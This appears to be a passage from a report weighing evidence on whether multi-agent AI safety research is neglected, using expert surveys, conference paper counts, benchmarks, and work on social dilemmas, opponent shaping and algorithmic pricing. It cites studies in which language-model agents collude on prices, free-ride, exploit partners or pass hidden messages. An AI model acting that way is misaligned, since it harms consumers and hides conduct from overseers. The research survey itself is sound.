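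The panel considered 24 risks, including "multi-agent risks", whose definition covers most of the failures and risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100bn in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

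They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The table compares multi-agent risks with the five risks the panel rated most severe under business as usual. The study's text gives exact figures mainly for the leading risks, so most entries for multi-agent risks are limits inferred from those figures.

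| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming expertise | Panel members naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 | at most 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 | 26.8% |
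| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 | at most 21.6% |
| **Multi-agent risks** | **at most 3.44** | **at least 5%** | **5–10%** | **109** | **at most 21.6%** |

Multi-agent risks were outside the top five for both severity and concern. This result deserves limited weight because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. For false information, for example, the 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

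The panel's estimate of a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from multi-agent risks within five years, even with sensible precautions, is a weaker argument for more research than it first appears, because the panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least 5%, including toxic content and systems that work less well for some groups of people. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would imply about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the numbers this way because the outcomes are probably correlated. Even so, the 5% minimum is better evidence of how this panel used the scale than of the danger from multi-agent risks, so the comparisons between risks are more informative than the percentages.

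### Experts judging their own subject

Panel members rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. This excludes uninformed guesses, but people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that, in earlier forecasting research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did.

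If every group exaggerated equally, the percentages would be too high but the order of the risks would be right. Unequal exaggeration could change the order, but the question about top concerns gives a partial check, because every expert could choose any three of the 24 risks. Multi-agent risks missed the top five here too, so their place outside the leading group does not depend on who claimed expertise in them.

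This question also has a weakness, because people may choose the risks they hear most about. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. A less familiar danger could rank lower for concern than for severity.

The study may also understate the danger from interaction between agents because of how it categorizes risks. It uses 24 separate categories, although real events often fit several. If a criminal used a thousand cooperating agents to attack a power grid, most experts would probably class it under weapons and cyberattacks. The "multi-agent risks" category would then cover only harms that have no more obvious heading.

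On the panel, 109 people (40%) claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, more than for weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests the subject is not obscure. But panelists claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average, and to join they needed a background in AI risk generally, not in each risk they rated. Many of the 109 may follow the subject without doing research on it. In the earlier survey, which recruited mainly through publications, only about seven people rated multi-agent areas, but that was mostly because few people replied. Neither figure can be used to estimate the size of the field.

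### Reconciling the two surveys

The surveys disagree less than they seem to, because they covered different topics. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance research, so they did not compare multi-agent areas with work on AI races. Their results also exclude all the areas on accountability, including one on concentrated power, because these received too few ratings. In the Delphi study, AI races and concentrated power both ranked in the top five.

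The surveys also use different thresholds for harm. A market crash caused by trading agents might easily cost $10bn, which would count as severe in the earlier survey, but it would need to cost more than $100bn to count as catastrophic in the later one. Someone could consistently believe that multi-agent failures are likely to cause large accidents, that $10m of research would help to prevent them, and that bioweapons are still the more likely cause of a million deaths.

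The Delphi study cannot test that last belief about research, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether anyone could reduce each risk, or at what cost. They did ask who should be responsible. Their example of a disagreement that more data would not resolve is whether the companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. This fits the funders' argument that some multi-agent problems are no single company's responsibility, but unclear responsibility does not show that there is too little research.

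### The question neither survey asked

Specialists think multi-agent research could prevent serious harm, and a broader panel thinks the risk is real but probably not the worst one. The surveys contain almost no information about how much work is already being done.

The earlier survey came closest, with optional written questions about which challenge in a category could benefit most from further funding and what the main obstacles were. Five respondents wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent, but they were among the 31 who had favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues report no similar count for multi-agent research.

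Older surveys are unlikely to show whether the area is neglected. O'Brien and colleagues looked for earlier expert surveys and found that the few published ones covered governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety. None compared technical areas with one another. That leaves Critch's 2020 table as the most direct rating of neglect, and it records one person's opinion.

The survey of research areas offers some evidence on whether the work is missing or merely scattered. Its description of "safety and emergent functionality" includes applying lessons from multi-agent reinforcement learning to systems built on language models, and its description of "network effects and destabilising dynamics" includes applying lessons from finance and energy grids. Both areas scored well, so the raters may have thought that some of the remaining work was to apply existing knowledge. But each description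 also includes several other tasks, and a rater who gave the area a 5 might have had any of them in mind.

A new survey could ask how much effort each area gets compared with what it needs, but the answers would depend heavily on which experts it asked, because economists and safety researchers would have different papers in mind. Counting papers classified as AI safety also requires choosing what to include, but readers can see that choice.

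## Counts of papers classified as AI safety

Counting papers measures existing work more directly than surveying experts does. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It classifies 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. Only 45 of these are on multi-agent safety, compared with 657 on interpretability.

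### The conference count

The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified every paper from its title and abstract. It first put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each AI safety paper to exactly one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The people running the project adjusted the instructions until they thought the sorting was fair, and published the instructions, the results and the model's reasoning for each paper.

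A paper can reach the multi-agent subdomain only if the model has already classified it as AI safety. If a paper describes how competing agents exhaust a shared resource and how to stop them, but never mentions safety, the model may classify it as "general capabilities", which excludes it from the second step.

| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
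| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| **Multi-agent safety** | **45** | **1.9%** |
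| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

The number of papers classified as AI safety grew from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. If multi-agent safety had always made up 1.9% of safety papers, it would have had about 4 papers from 2019 to 2023, 7 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 19 in 2026. These figures are illustrative, since its share may have changed over time.

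### What ninth place means

Multi-agent safety ranks ninth of 17 topics by number of papers, exactly in the middle, so it is not unusually small for a safety topic at these conferences. It has five times as many papers as control and more than twenty times as many as AI welfare. This count does not support the claim that multi-agent safety is more neglected than other areas of AI safety, and a funder who went by this count alone would turn to control, model organisms or AI welfare first.

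The count does support a different claim of relative neglect, Hammond and colleagues' statement that the vast majority of safety research concerns a single AI system. Six large subdomains contain 89% of the papers, and most work in them deals with one model at a time. The average subdomain has 137 papers, three times as many as multi-agent safety. Multi-agent safety can be very small and still rank in the middle because more than half the subdomains are very small.

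Multi-agent safety's rank also depends on how the project divided papers into subdomains. Scheming, control and model organisms all concern a model that might work against its overseers. If they were combined into one subdomain, it would have 48 papers and rank above multi-agent safety. Multi-agent safety would rank seventh with eleven more papers and tenth with twelve fewer.

A low count at these conferences also doesn't prove that few people work on a subject. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new safety papers every day, has AI control as one of its ten main headings, which suggests that more than a few people write about it. (It has a heading for "Agent Safety" but none for multi-agent safety.) *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists six benchmarks, or standard tests, of whether agents evade or resist human control, and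 only one of them had passed peer review by early 2026. Much of this work evidently appears elsewhere first, and the same may be true of multi-agent safety.

In absolute terms, 45 papers in seven and a half years is very few. They average six a year across three conferences that accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025. But this count is the figure most sensitive to papers that the classifier left out of AI safety.

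### How many papers the label could miss

The classifier put 53,466 papers outside AI safety. Suppose that 0.5% of them, one in 200, were really about multi-agent risk. This is an assumption, not a measurement. It would add

53,466 × 0.005 ≈ 267 papers,

about six times the 45 that the project counted. The table shows what other rates would do.

| Assumed share of "not safety" papers that concern multi-agent risk | Papers added | New multi-agent total | Rank if no other subdomain gains |
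|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 45 | 9th |
| 0.1% | 53 | 98 | 7th |
| 0.5% | 267 | 312 | 3rd |
| 1% | 535 | 580 | 2nd |

A rate of 0.084%, or about one paper in 1,200, would double the total. Very few classifiers are accurate enough to rule that out, so 45 is a poor estimate of how much relevant research these conferences publish, though a better one of how much of that research is presented as AI safety.

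The last column favors multi-agent safety, because a broader definition would add papers to other subdomains too. The class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability, for example, presumably contains many papers that would then count as interpretability. Multi-agent safety would rank higher only if it lost a larger share of its papers at the first step than other subdomains did. That seems likely, since multi-agent reinforcement learning is a large field whose researchers mostly don't describe their work as safety research, but the conference data alone cannot confirm it.

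Because the project's data are public, anyone could test the assumption by reading a random sample of the papers outside AI safety. At a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 should contain about five on multi-agent risk. If it contained none, the true rate would probably be below 0.3% (with 95% confidence), so the classifier would have missed at most about 160 papers. Searching the abstracts for words such as "multi-agent" and "auction" first would save a lot of reading but would miss papers that use other terms.

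Someone reading the abstracts would still have to decide which papers count as AI safety. A paper on training agents to share a road without crashing is arguably about miscoordination, or it may simply be about driving. Two sensible people could read the same 1,000 abstracts and reach very different totals.

### Which way the method errs

Allowing only one subdomain per paper probably lowers the multi-agent count. "Multi-agent" describes a setting, while most of the other subdomains describe a method or a kind of failure, so the categories overlap. A paper on monitoring a group of agents for collusion belongs in two of them but counts toward only one.

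Papers can also be wrongly counted as multi-agent safety, such as a paper on monitoring in general that uses several agents as its example. But the six largest subdomains contain 2,061 papers. If only 1% of those were mainly about groups of agents, the multi-agent total would rise by about 21. Nearly half of the 45 papers classified as multi-agent safety would have to be misclassified to cancel that out.

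Relying on titles and abstracts has a less predictable effect on the count. An abstract may lower it by leaving out a multi-agent experiment that takes up a third of the paper, or raise it by mentioning safety in the last sentence because the topic has become popular. The second effect has probably become stronger since 2019, so some of the growth in safety papers may only reflect more frequent use of the word. The people who ran the project also concede that they may have included some narrow papers with only a vague connection to realistic risks.

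Counting only papers from the selected conferences lowers the count for every subdomain, because much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. It lowers the share of multi-agent safety only if researchers in this area publish elsewhere more often than other safety researchers do. Many of them probably do, because they can also submit to specialist conferences on multi-agent systems, on economics and computation, or on computer security.

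In the benchmark taxonomy, only two of nine benchmarks on multi-agent risks had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with five of seven on agents' memory. A count restricted to conference papers would have missed at least seven of the nine at that point. This evidence is indirect, since benchmarks are only one kind of research, and some of the seven may since have been accepted at a conference. Tests of human control also had a low rate of peer review, so the pattern may not be specific to multi-agent work.

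### Other counts and their denominators

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how papers on AI safety and AI ethics relate to each other. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects AI risks from existing lists. Together with the benchmark taxonomy, these sources give shares for multi-agent work ranging from 2% to 23%, mainly because each count has a different denominator.

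| Source | What it counts | Multi-agent | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference count | Safety papers at three conferences | 45 | 2,328 | 1.9% |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entries in lists of AI risks | about 46 | 1,612 | 3% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Papers that engage with both safety and ethics | 6 | 163 | 3.7% |
| Slattery and colleagues | Documents that list AI risks | 3 | 65 | 5% |
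| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* | Benchmarks of agent safety | 9 | 40 | 22.5% |

**Safety and ethics.** Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, split almost equally between safety and ethics. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. More than 95% scored low on both. They then used a second model to sort the contents of the remaining 163 papers, taken from the full texts, into 15 themes. The rarest theme, found in six of the 163, was that the safety of individual systems does not establish collective safety. It covers collusion, correlated failures and failures of coordination between AI systems.

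The six papers could not have included a safety paper about collusion that ignored ethics. Such papers exist, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name multi-agent collusion as a concern found mostly on the safety side. Their result therefore shows how rarely the two fields discuss groups of AI systems together, not how many safety papers cover the subject. Some ethics researchers also worry about groups of agents, because agents built from the same components may all fail in the same way.

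Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked the language model's scores by scoring 272 of the papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of scores reached 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair is the better measure of independent agreement. The conference classifier may have done better, because naming a paper's topic is easier than judging how deeply it engages with another field. Still, a few mistakes could noticeably change the count for a category with only 45 papers.

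Google DeepMind has complained that most safety evaluations look at models in isolation, a claim we can test by counting benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine focus mainly on multi-agent risks, the most for any of the taxonomy's ten kinds of risk. Memory is second with seven, and no benchmark focuses mainly on robustness.

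The complaint is right about most of these benchmarks, but the researchers who design them are not ignoring interaction. The collection is also the most favourable place to look for interaction, because it excludes tests of language models that only produce text, and those tests usually involve a single model. It does not cover the tests that companies run privately before a release.

Some of the nine papers show why a separate category is useful. AgentLeak follows private data through 1,000 scenarios in which agents exchange messages and share a memory. An auditor who checked only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations. SafeAgents ran existing tests on teams of agents. On one test involving risky code, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator.

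The number of benchmarks makes the area look better covered than it is. All nine run in closed test environments and give agents a limited set of tools. Six don't measure whether the agents still do useful work, so a team of agents that refused every request could get an excellent score. None tests how one agent's failure cascades through the others, a danger that Hammond and colleagues describe under network effects. A funder could reasonably prioritize more realistic benchmarks over another of the same type.

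By March 2025, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,612 entries from 65 documents that list AI risks and sorted them into 24 categories, which Saeri and colleagues later put to their expert panel. About 3% of the entries concern multi-agent risks (a total of 46 fits the published percentages). They come from only three documents, one of which is the survey by Hammond and colleagues. These counts measure attention to risks rather than the amount of research on them.

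AI races, by contrast, account for 1% of the entries but appear in 21% of the documents, so many documents that list the dangers of AI mention races briefly. Most leave out multi-agent risks, and the few that include them go into detail. We would expect this if a small group of specialists studied the subject and others had yet to notice it. But a passing mention of runaway trading algorithms might be counted under another category, such as lack of robustness, which would make multi-agent risks look rarer than they are.

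These percentages are also slightly out of date. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine documents and brought the total to more than 1,700 entries. One addition is a large 2024 research agenda on language models that discusses safety failures between agents. The database aims to be comprehensive but had lacked this major source on the subject for more than a year.

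Policy documents show a similar gap. The MIT AI Risk Repository also used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents, mostly proposals from the US government, covered each of the 24 categories. Multi-agent risks were among the five categories covered by the fewest documents, along with AI welfare and environmental harm. The model tended to overrate documents that used governance language, so overly strict ratings are unlikely to explain the result. The finding supports the Cooperative AI Foundation's complaint about policy discussion, at least for the United States.

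### Categories that someone chose in advance

Every count depends on a list of categories, and early lists had no category for multi-agent safety. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, was one of the first maps of the field. CSET analysts searched a huge collection of scientific papers, grouped by who cites whom, for three kinds of safety work: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means teaching a system what its objective should be.

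None of the three areas involves interaction between AI systems. CSET stated that the list was not exhaustive and that later studies could add other areas, so its map is not evidence that multi-agent research was missing. CSET adapted the list from a 2018 post by DeepMind's safety team and from example topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The safety problems that interested a company and a funder therefore shaped what others measured. Multi-agent safety now has its own subdomain in the conference count, which makes it visible but also means that comparing this count with those early maps can't show how much the area has grown.

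Definitions can change the size of the whole field even more than the size of one part. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with minimal side effects. By that standard, the Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies a total of around 56,000. The conference project found 585 safety papers in the same six years.

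This hundredfold difference comes partly from covering many more journals and conferences, and partly from using a broader definition of AI safety. A study of warehouse robots that avoid blocking one another would arguably qualify under the Observatory's definition, but probably not under one that centres on advanced models and misalignment. Under the broad definition, multi-agent safety could include many more papers and still be a small share of AI safety, because that definition also includes thousands of papers on ordinary reliability.

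Some people find AI safety papers by following citations instead of applying a fixed definition. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its creator collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and Anthropic's Claude then kept the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. This method finds preprints that a conference count would miss, but it favours work that cites the starting set. An economist writing about pricing algorithms that learn to collude has little reason to cite three of those papers, so Claude would probably never be given the article to classify.

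Counting only papers from safety organisations would be narrower still. The conference project searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed links for about 600. Linked papers made up 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the trend. Most of the recent growth in safety-labelled work has therefore come from people outside the organisations that usually describe which areas are neglected. Those organisations may know little about this outside work, even if they know their own colleagues' work well.

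## Work in game theory, multi-agent reinforcement learning and economics

Economists, game theorists and computer scientists publish far more papers on interacting agents than the 45 safety papers in the conference count. Some of this work describes the same failures that worry safety researchers, but much of it is about robots, transport or evolutionary biology.

### How large these literatures are

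The preprint server arXiv has a category for multi-agent systems. Its listing for October 2020, *Multiagent Systems* (2020), has 92 entries, and its listing for October 2025, *Multiagent Systems* (2025), has 274, about three times as many. The pace has probably risen since then. *Multiagent Systems* (2026) has 115 entries for the five listing days to 3 June 2026, a rate of nearly 500 a month, although five days is a small sample.

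These totals include papers from other fields, such as machine learning, that are also listed under multi-agent systems. In *Multiagent Systems*, the December 2022 listing, 22 of the 78 entries had multi-agent systems as their main category. At least 50 entries did in October 2025, so the core of the field has grown too.

Few of the papers concern safety. Judging by their titles, about six of the first 50 in the October 2025 listing are about conflict, collusion or other harm among agents. *Audit the Whisper*, for example, is about detecting language-model agents that collude through hidden messages, and *The Social Cost of Intelligence* is about stereotypes that spread and grow within groups of agents. The rest include papers on mapping the plume of the river Douro, managing Alzheimer's disease and ride sharing.

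If 6 in 50 were typical of all 274 entries, that month would contain about 33 relevant papers. This estimate is rough because titles can be misleading and the first 50 entries are not a random sample. But even a quarter of that rate would mean about 100 papers a year, compared with an average of six a year in the conference count. Part of the difference is because preprints don't need reviewers' approval.

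The field's main conference is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), run by the non-profit IFAAMAS. In 2025, reviewers assessed 1,021 submissions and accepted 250 as full papers and 158 as extended abstracts (IFAAMAS, *Welcome Message from the Chairs*, 2025). In 2026, they assessed 1,359 and accepted 338 as full papers and 193 as extended abstracts (IFAAMAS, *Welcome Message from the Chairs*, 2026). The table shows submissions in the most relevant areas. The organisers call these numbers approximate, and the full lists do not add up to the number of papers reviewed.

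| Area of AAMAS | Submissions, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and adaptation | 278 | 385 |
| Game theory and economic paradigms | 208 | 285 |
| Generative and agentic AI | (no such area) | 191 |
| Coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics | 54 | 53 |

The last area, probably the closest to safety, did not grow, and its share of all listed submissions fell from 5.6% to 3.4%. Some authors may have submitted to the new area instead, but there is no sign in the figures that the boom in agents has led to a boom in research on the norms agents should follow.

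Game theory is much older and harder to measure as a whole. *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019) covers only the prisoner's dilemma, from 1951 to 2018, and finds an average of 43 articles a year. The 545 single-author articles made up 22% of the collection, which implies a total of about 2,500. The most prolific author, with 83 articles, is the physicist Matjaž Perc, so a large part of this literature is not about AI.

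Multi-agent reinforcement learning seems to have no comparable count. The closest is *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), which uses papers from 2016 to 2022 to examine how researchers score their algorithms. Its sample was meant to cover the most widely used algorithms, not every paper.

Adding these numbers would count some papers twice. Two of the first 50 papers in the October 2025 listing also appeared at AAMAS 2026, and two more appeared at NeurIPS, one of the three conferences in the conference count.

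### Learning in social dilemmas

The shared computing budget is a social dilemma with two agents. If both agents hold back, each researcher gets 3, and if both grab, each gets 2. If only one grabs, its researcher gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning build such dilemmas into simple video games. In one type, agents eat apples that grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. Each agent learns by trial and error from its own reward, so it has a reason to eat the last apple before another agent does. In a related game from 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind gave two agents a beam that could briefly remove the other from the game. The agents learned to use it more aggressively when apples were scarce.

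Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned such games into a test suite called Melting Pot. A developer trains a group of agents in a game, then places them among agents that were not in their training and measures the trained agents' average reward. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, and a 2022 version had more than 250.

The payoff table shows why strangers matter. Suppose the same two agents share the budget for ten nights. Each number is one researcher's total payoff, given her agent's strategy and the other agent's.

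| Her agent's strategy | With a copy of itself | With an agent that always grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds back | 30 | 10 |
| Always grabs | 20 | 20 |
| Holds back first, then copies the other's last move | 30 | 19 |

A developer who tested agents only with their own copies would rate the first and third strategies equally. Against an agent that always grabs, the first strategy gets 1 every night, while the third loses once and then defends itself. Google DeepMind's complaint about testing models in isolation therefore also applies, though less strongly, to tests that use several copies of one model.

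*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) later tested language models on a similar dilemma, a public goods game. Players contributed to a shared pot, which grew and was then split equally among everyone, including those who had paid nothing. They could also pay to punish or reward one another. Some ordinary language models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, tended to free-ride. This is evidence against the hope that better reasoning alone will end such conflicts, although the o1 models are now old.

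### Opponent shaping

An ordinary learning agent treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. It works out which change to its own behaviour would have earned a higher reward, given what the others were doing, and makes that change. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that the others are also learning and that what they learn depends on how it treats them.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable settings of two agents, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. The new method instead increases

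V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the second agent's next learning step, and η is the step size. Since V₂ depends on θ₁, the first agent can influence which way the second one learns.

In the computing budget example, suppose agent A holds back with probability p on the night after B held back, and with probability q on the night after B grabbed. B's researcher always gains 1 on the night B grabs. But she also gains 2 whenever A holds back, so B's grabbing reduces her average gain on the next night by 2(p − q). B will learn to hold back if 2(p − q) is greater than 1, that is, if p exceeds q by more than one half.

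If A reciprocates fully (p = 1, q = 0), B learns to hold back and both researchers get 3, a fair cooperative outcome. But A can also use the same skill for extortion. If it keeps q at 0 and lowers p to just above one half, B still learns to hold back, while A grabs nearly half the time. A's researcher then averages almost 3.5, and B's averages barely more than the 2 she would get if both agents always grabbed.

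Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if neither does. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged about −1.98 a round, so they almost never cooperated. Pairs that both used the new method averaged about −1.06, mostly by learning to reciprocate cooperation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) was the first study to try opponent shaping with language models. Two agents learned from playing repeated games with small payoff tables, and one of them, the "shaper", was trained to influence how its partner learned. In the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, the partner was steered into behaviour the shaper could exploit. In games where the players had more to gain together, the shaper steered both towards the better outcome.

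The experiment confirms that both possibilities exist for language models, but its direct relevance depends on how companies deploy them. Many deployed models don't change their weights during use, so a rival has less learning to shape. The risk would be greater for agents that keep a memory of past dealings or that a company retrains on records of those dealings.

### Pricing algorithms

The economics paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated the petrol station problem with two competing firms that each left its prices to a simple learning algorithm. In every round, each algorithm received the previous round's prices and set its new price from 15 options. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

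The economists measured the outcome by

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0% means ordinary competition, and 100% means the two firms earn as much as if they were one company. In the main version of the experiment, the average gain was about 85%, which would be 2.85 in the earlier payoff table, where competition earned each station 2 and high prices earned each 3. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, so adding competitors made collusion harder but did not prevent it.

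High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an algorithm may have failed to learn that undercutting pays. So the economists forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high level. The punishment made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from cutting prices.

One weakness was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. A shop that changed its prices daily would take a thousand years to complete 365,000 rounds. Language models seem to have removed this obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices, and the agents settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, greatly affected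 how high prices went.

More recent work extends the result to other kinds of market. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents chose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and learned to divide the market between them without being told to collude. It also cites evidence that telling agents not to collude can fail when the incentives are strong, while a separate system that enforces the rules as the agents act can reduce collusion.

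These experiments and the rise in petrol margins in Germany make algorithmic pricing the best example for the view that work on multi-agent AI safety exists under other names. Economists identified the harm, measured it and showed the mechanism before most AI safety researchers had written about it.

### Three tests of relevance

Counting such work as multi-agent safety requires a rule for which papers qualify. Three questions exclude most of the irrelevant ones: are the agents' interests mixed, does the bad outcome harm somebody rather than only lower a score, and could the result apply to the agents people use today?

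The table applies them to five papers. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games*, by Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, is one of the first 50 papers in *Multiagent Systems* for October 2025.

| Paper | Mixed interests? | Harm, not only a lower score? | Applies to today's agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, on pricing | Yes | Yes: buyers pay more | Yes: language models behave similarly |
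| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | Yes | Yes, when the shaper exploits its partner | Yes, if the agents keep learning |
| Foerster and colleagues, on the original shaping method | Yes | Unclear: payoffs in an abstract game | Only after changes to the method |
| Psarou and colleagues, on self-driving cars | Yes: drivers compete for road space | Mild: presumably longer journeys | For cars that learn their routes, but less so for language models |
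| *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* | No: the agents share a goal | No: it concerns how to measure scores | Perhaps |

The last paper fails, although a keyword search for "cooperative" or "multi-agent" would find it. It may still help safety researchers, since careless scoring can also spoil a safety test, but that is true of most papers on statistics.

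A strict reader would count the first two papers and a lenient reader would count the first four, so the choice of reader alone could double the total. Most of the disagreement comes from the second test. For example, running out of fish in a simulated lake is a low score if the lake is only a game, but a harm if the lake represents a real fishery, and authors often don't say which they mean.

The first test is also too strict for single-principal teams. It would exclude the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which the agents all worked for one principal and the danger was to patients. A sensible exception is to include any paper that clearly passes the second test. Dropping the first test entirely, though, would add many papers on robots that share a goal and whose only problem is that they work slightly too slowly.

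Answers to the third test can change over time. In 2020 the pricing experiment was about a slow algorithm that few shops could have used in that form. It became much more relevant once language models behaved similarly. A count of relevant papers therefore needs a date, because older papers may become relevant as agents change.

### Do older results apply to language-model agents?

Hammond and colleagues found no real transfer of cooperation methods to language models in early 2025. Since then, there has been stronger evidence that problems transfer than that solutions do. A bad incentive is much the same for any kind of agent, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4 also kept prices high. A solution, however, usually depends on how a particular kind of agent works.

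Researchers kept the idea behind the original shaping method, for example, but had to rebuild the algorithm for LLM agents. The basic version predicts the other agent's next learning step from that agent's settings and learning rule, which no company will give to a competitor. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* therefore uses a new method, ShapeLLM, which works without this access and represents the history of play in ordinary text.

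Agents' beliefs raise a similar difficulty. According to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, traditional knowledge-based systems store facts explicitly, and an operator can add or correct one by "telling" the system. A language model has no such store. If a user tells it that Google has a new chief executive, it can use this in the current conversation, but the next user gets the old answer. Older protocols often assume that an agent records the promises it makes. A developer who wants language-model agents to keep promises must add a memory and make sure the agents consult it.

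It is also harder to guarantee how language models will behave. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) that many language models give different answers to the same input, even with settings meant to remove randomness. A designer can prove that a rule-based agent will stop when an alarm sounds, but cannot prove that a language model will, even if the alarm itself is reliable.

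To study whether better models will simply pick up the necessary social skills, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, tested 41 models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's LLaMA families, released between 2023 and 2025. Some tests covered mathematics, coding and science, while others covered understanding other people's beliefs and emotions, or planning together in four coordination games. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen models of two sizes.

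| Model size | Tests | First generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
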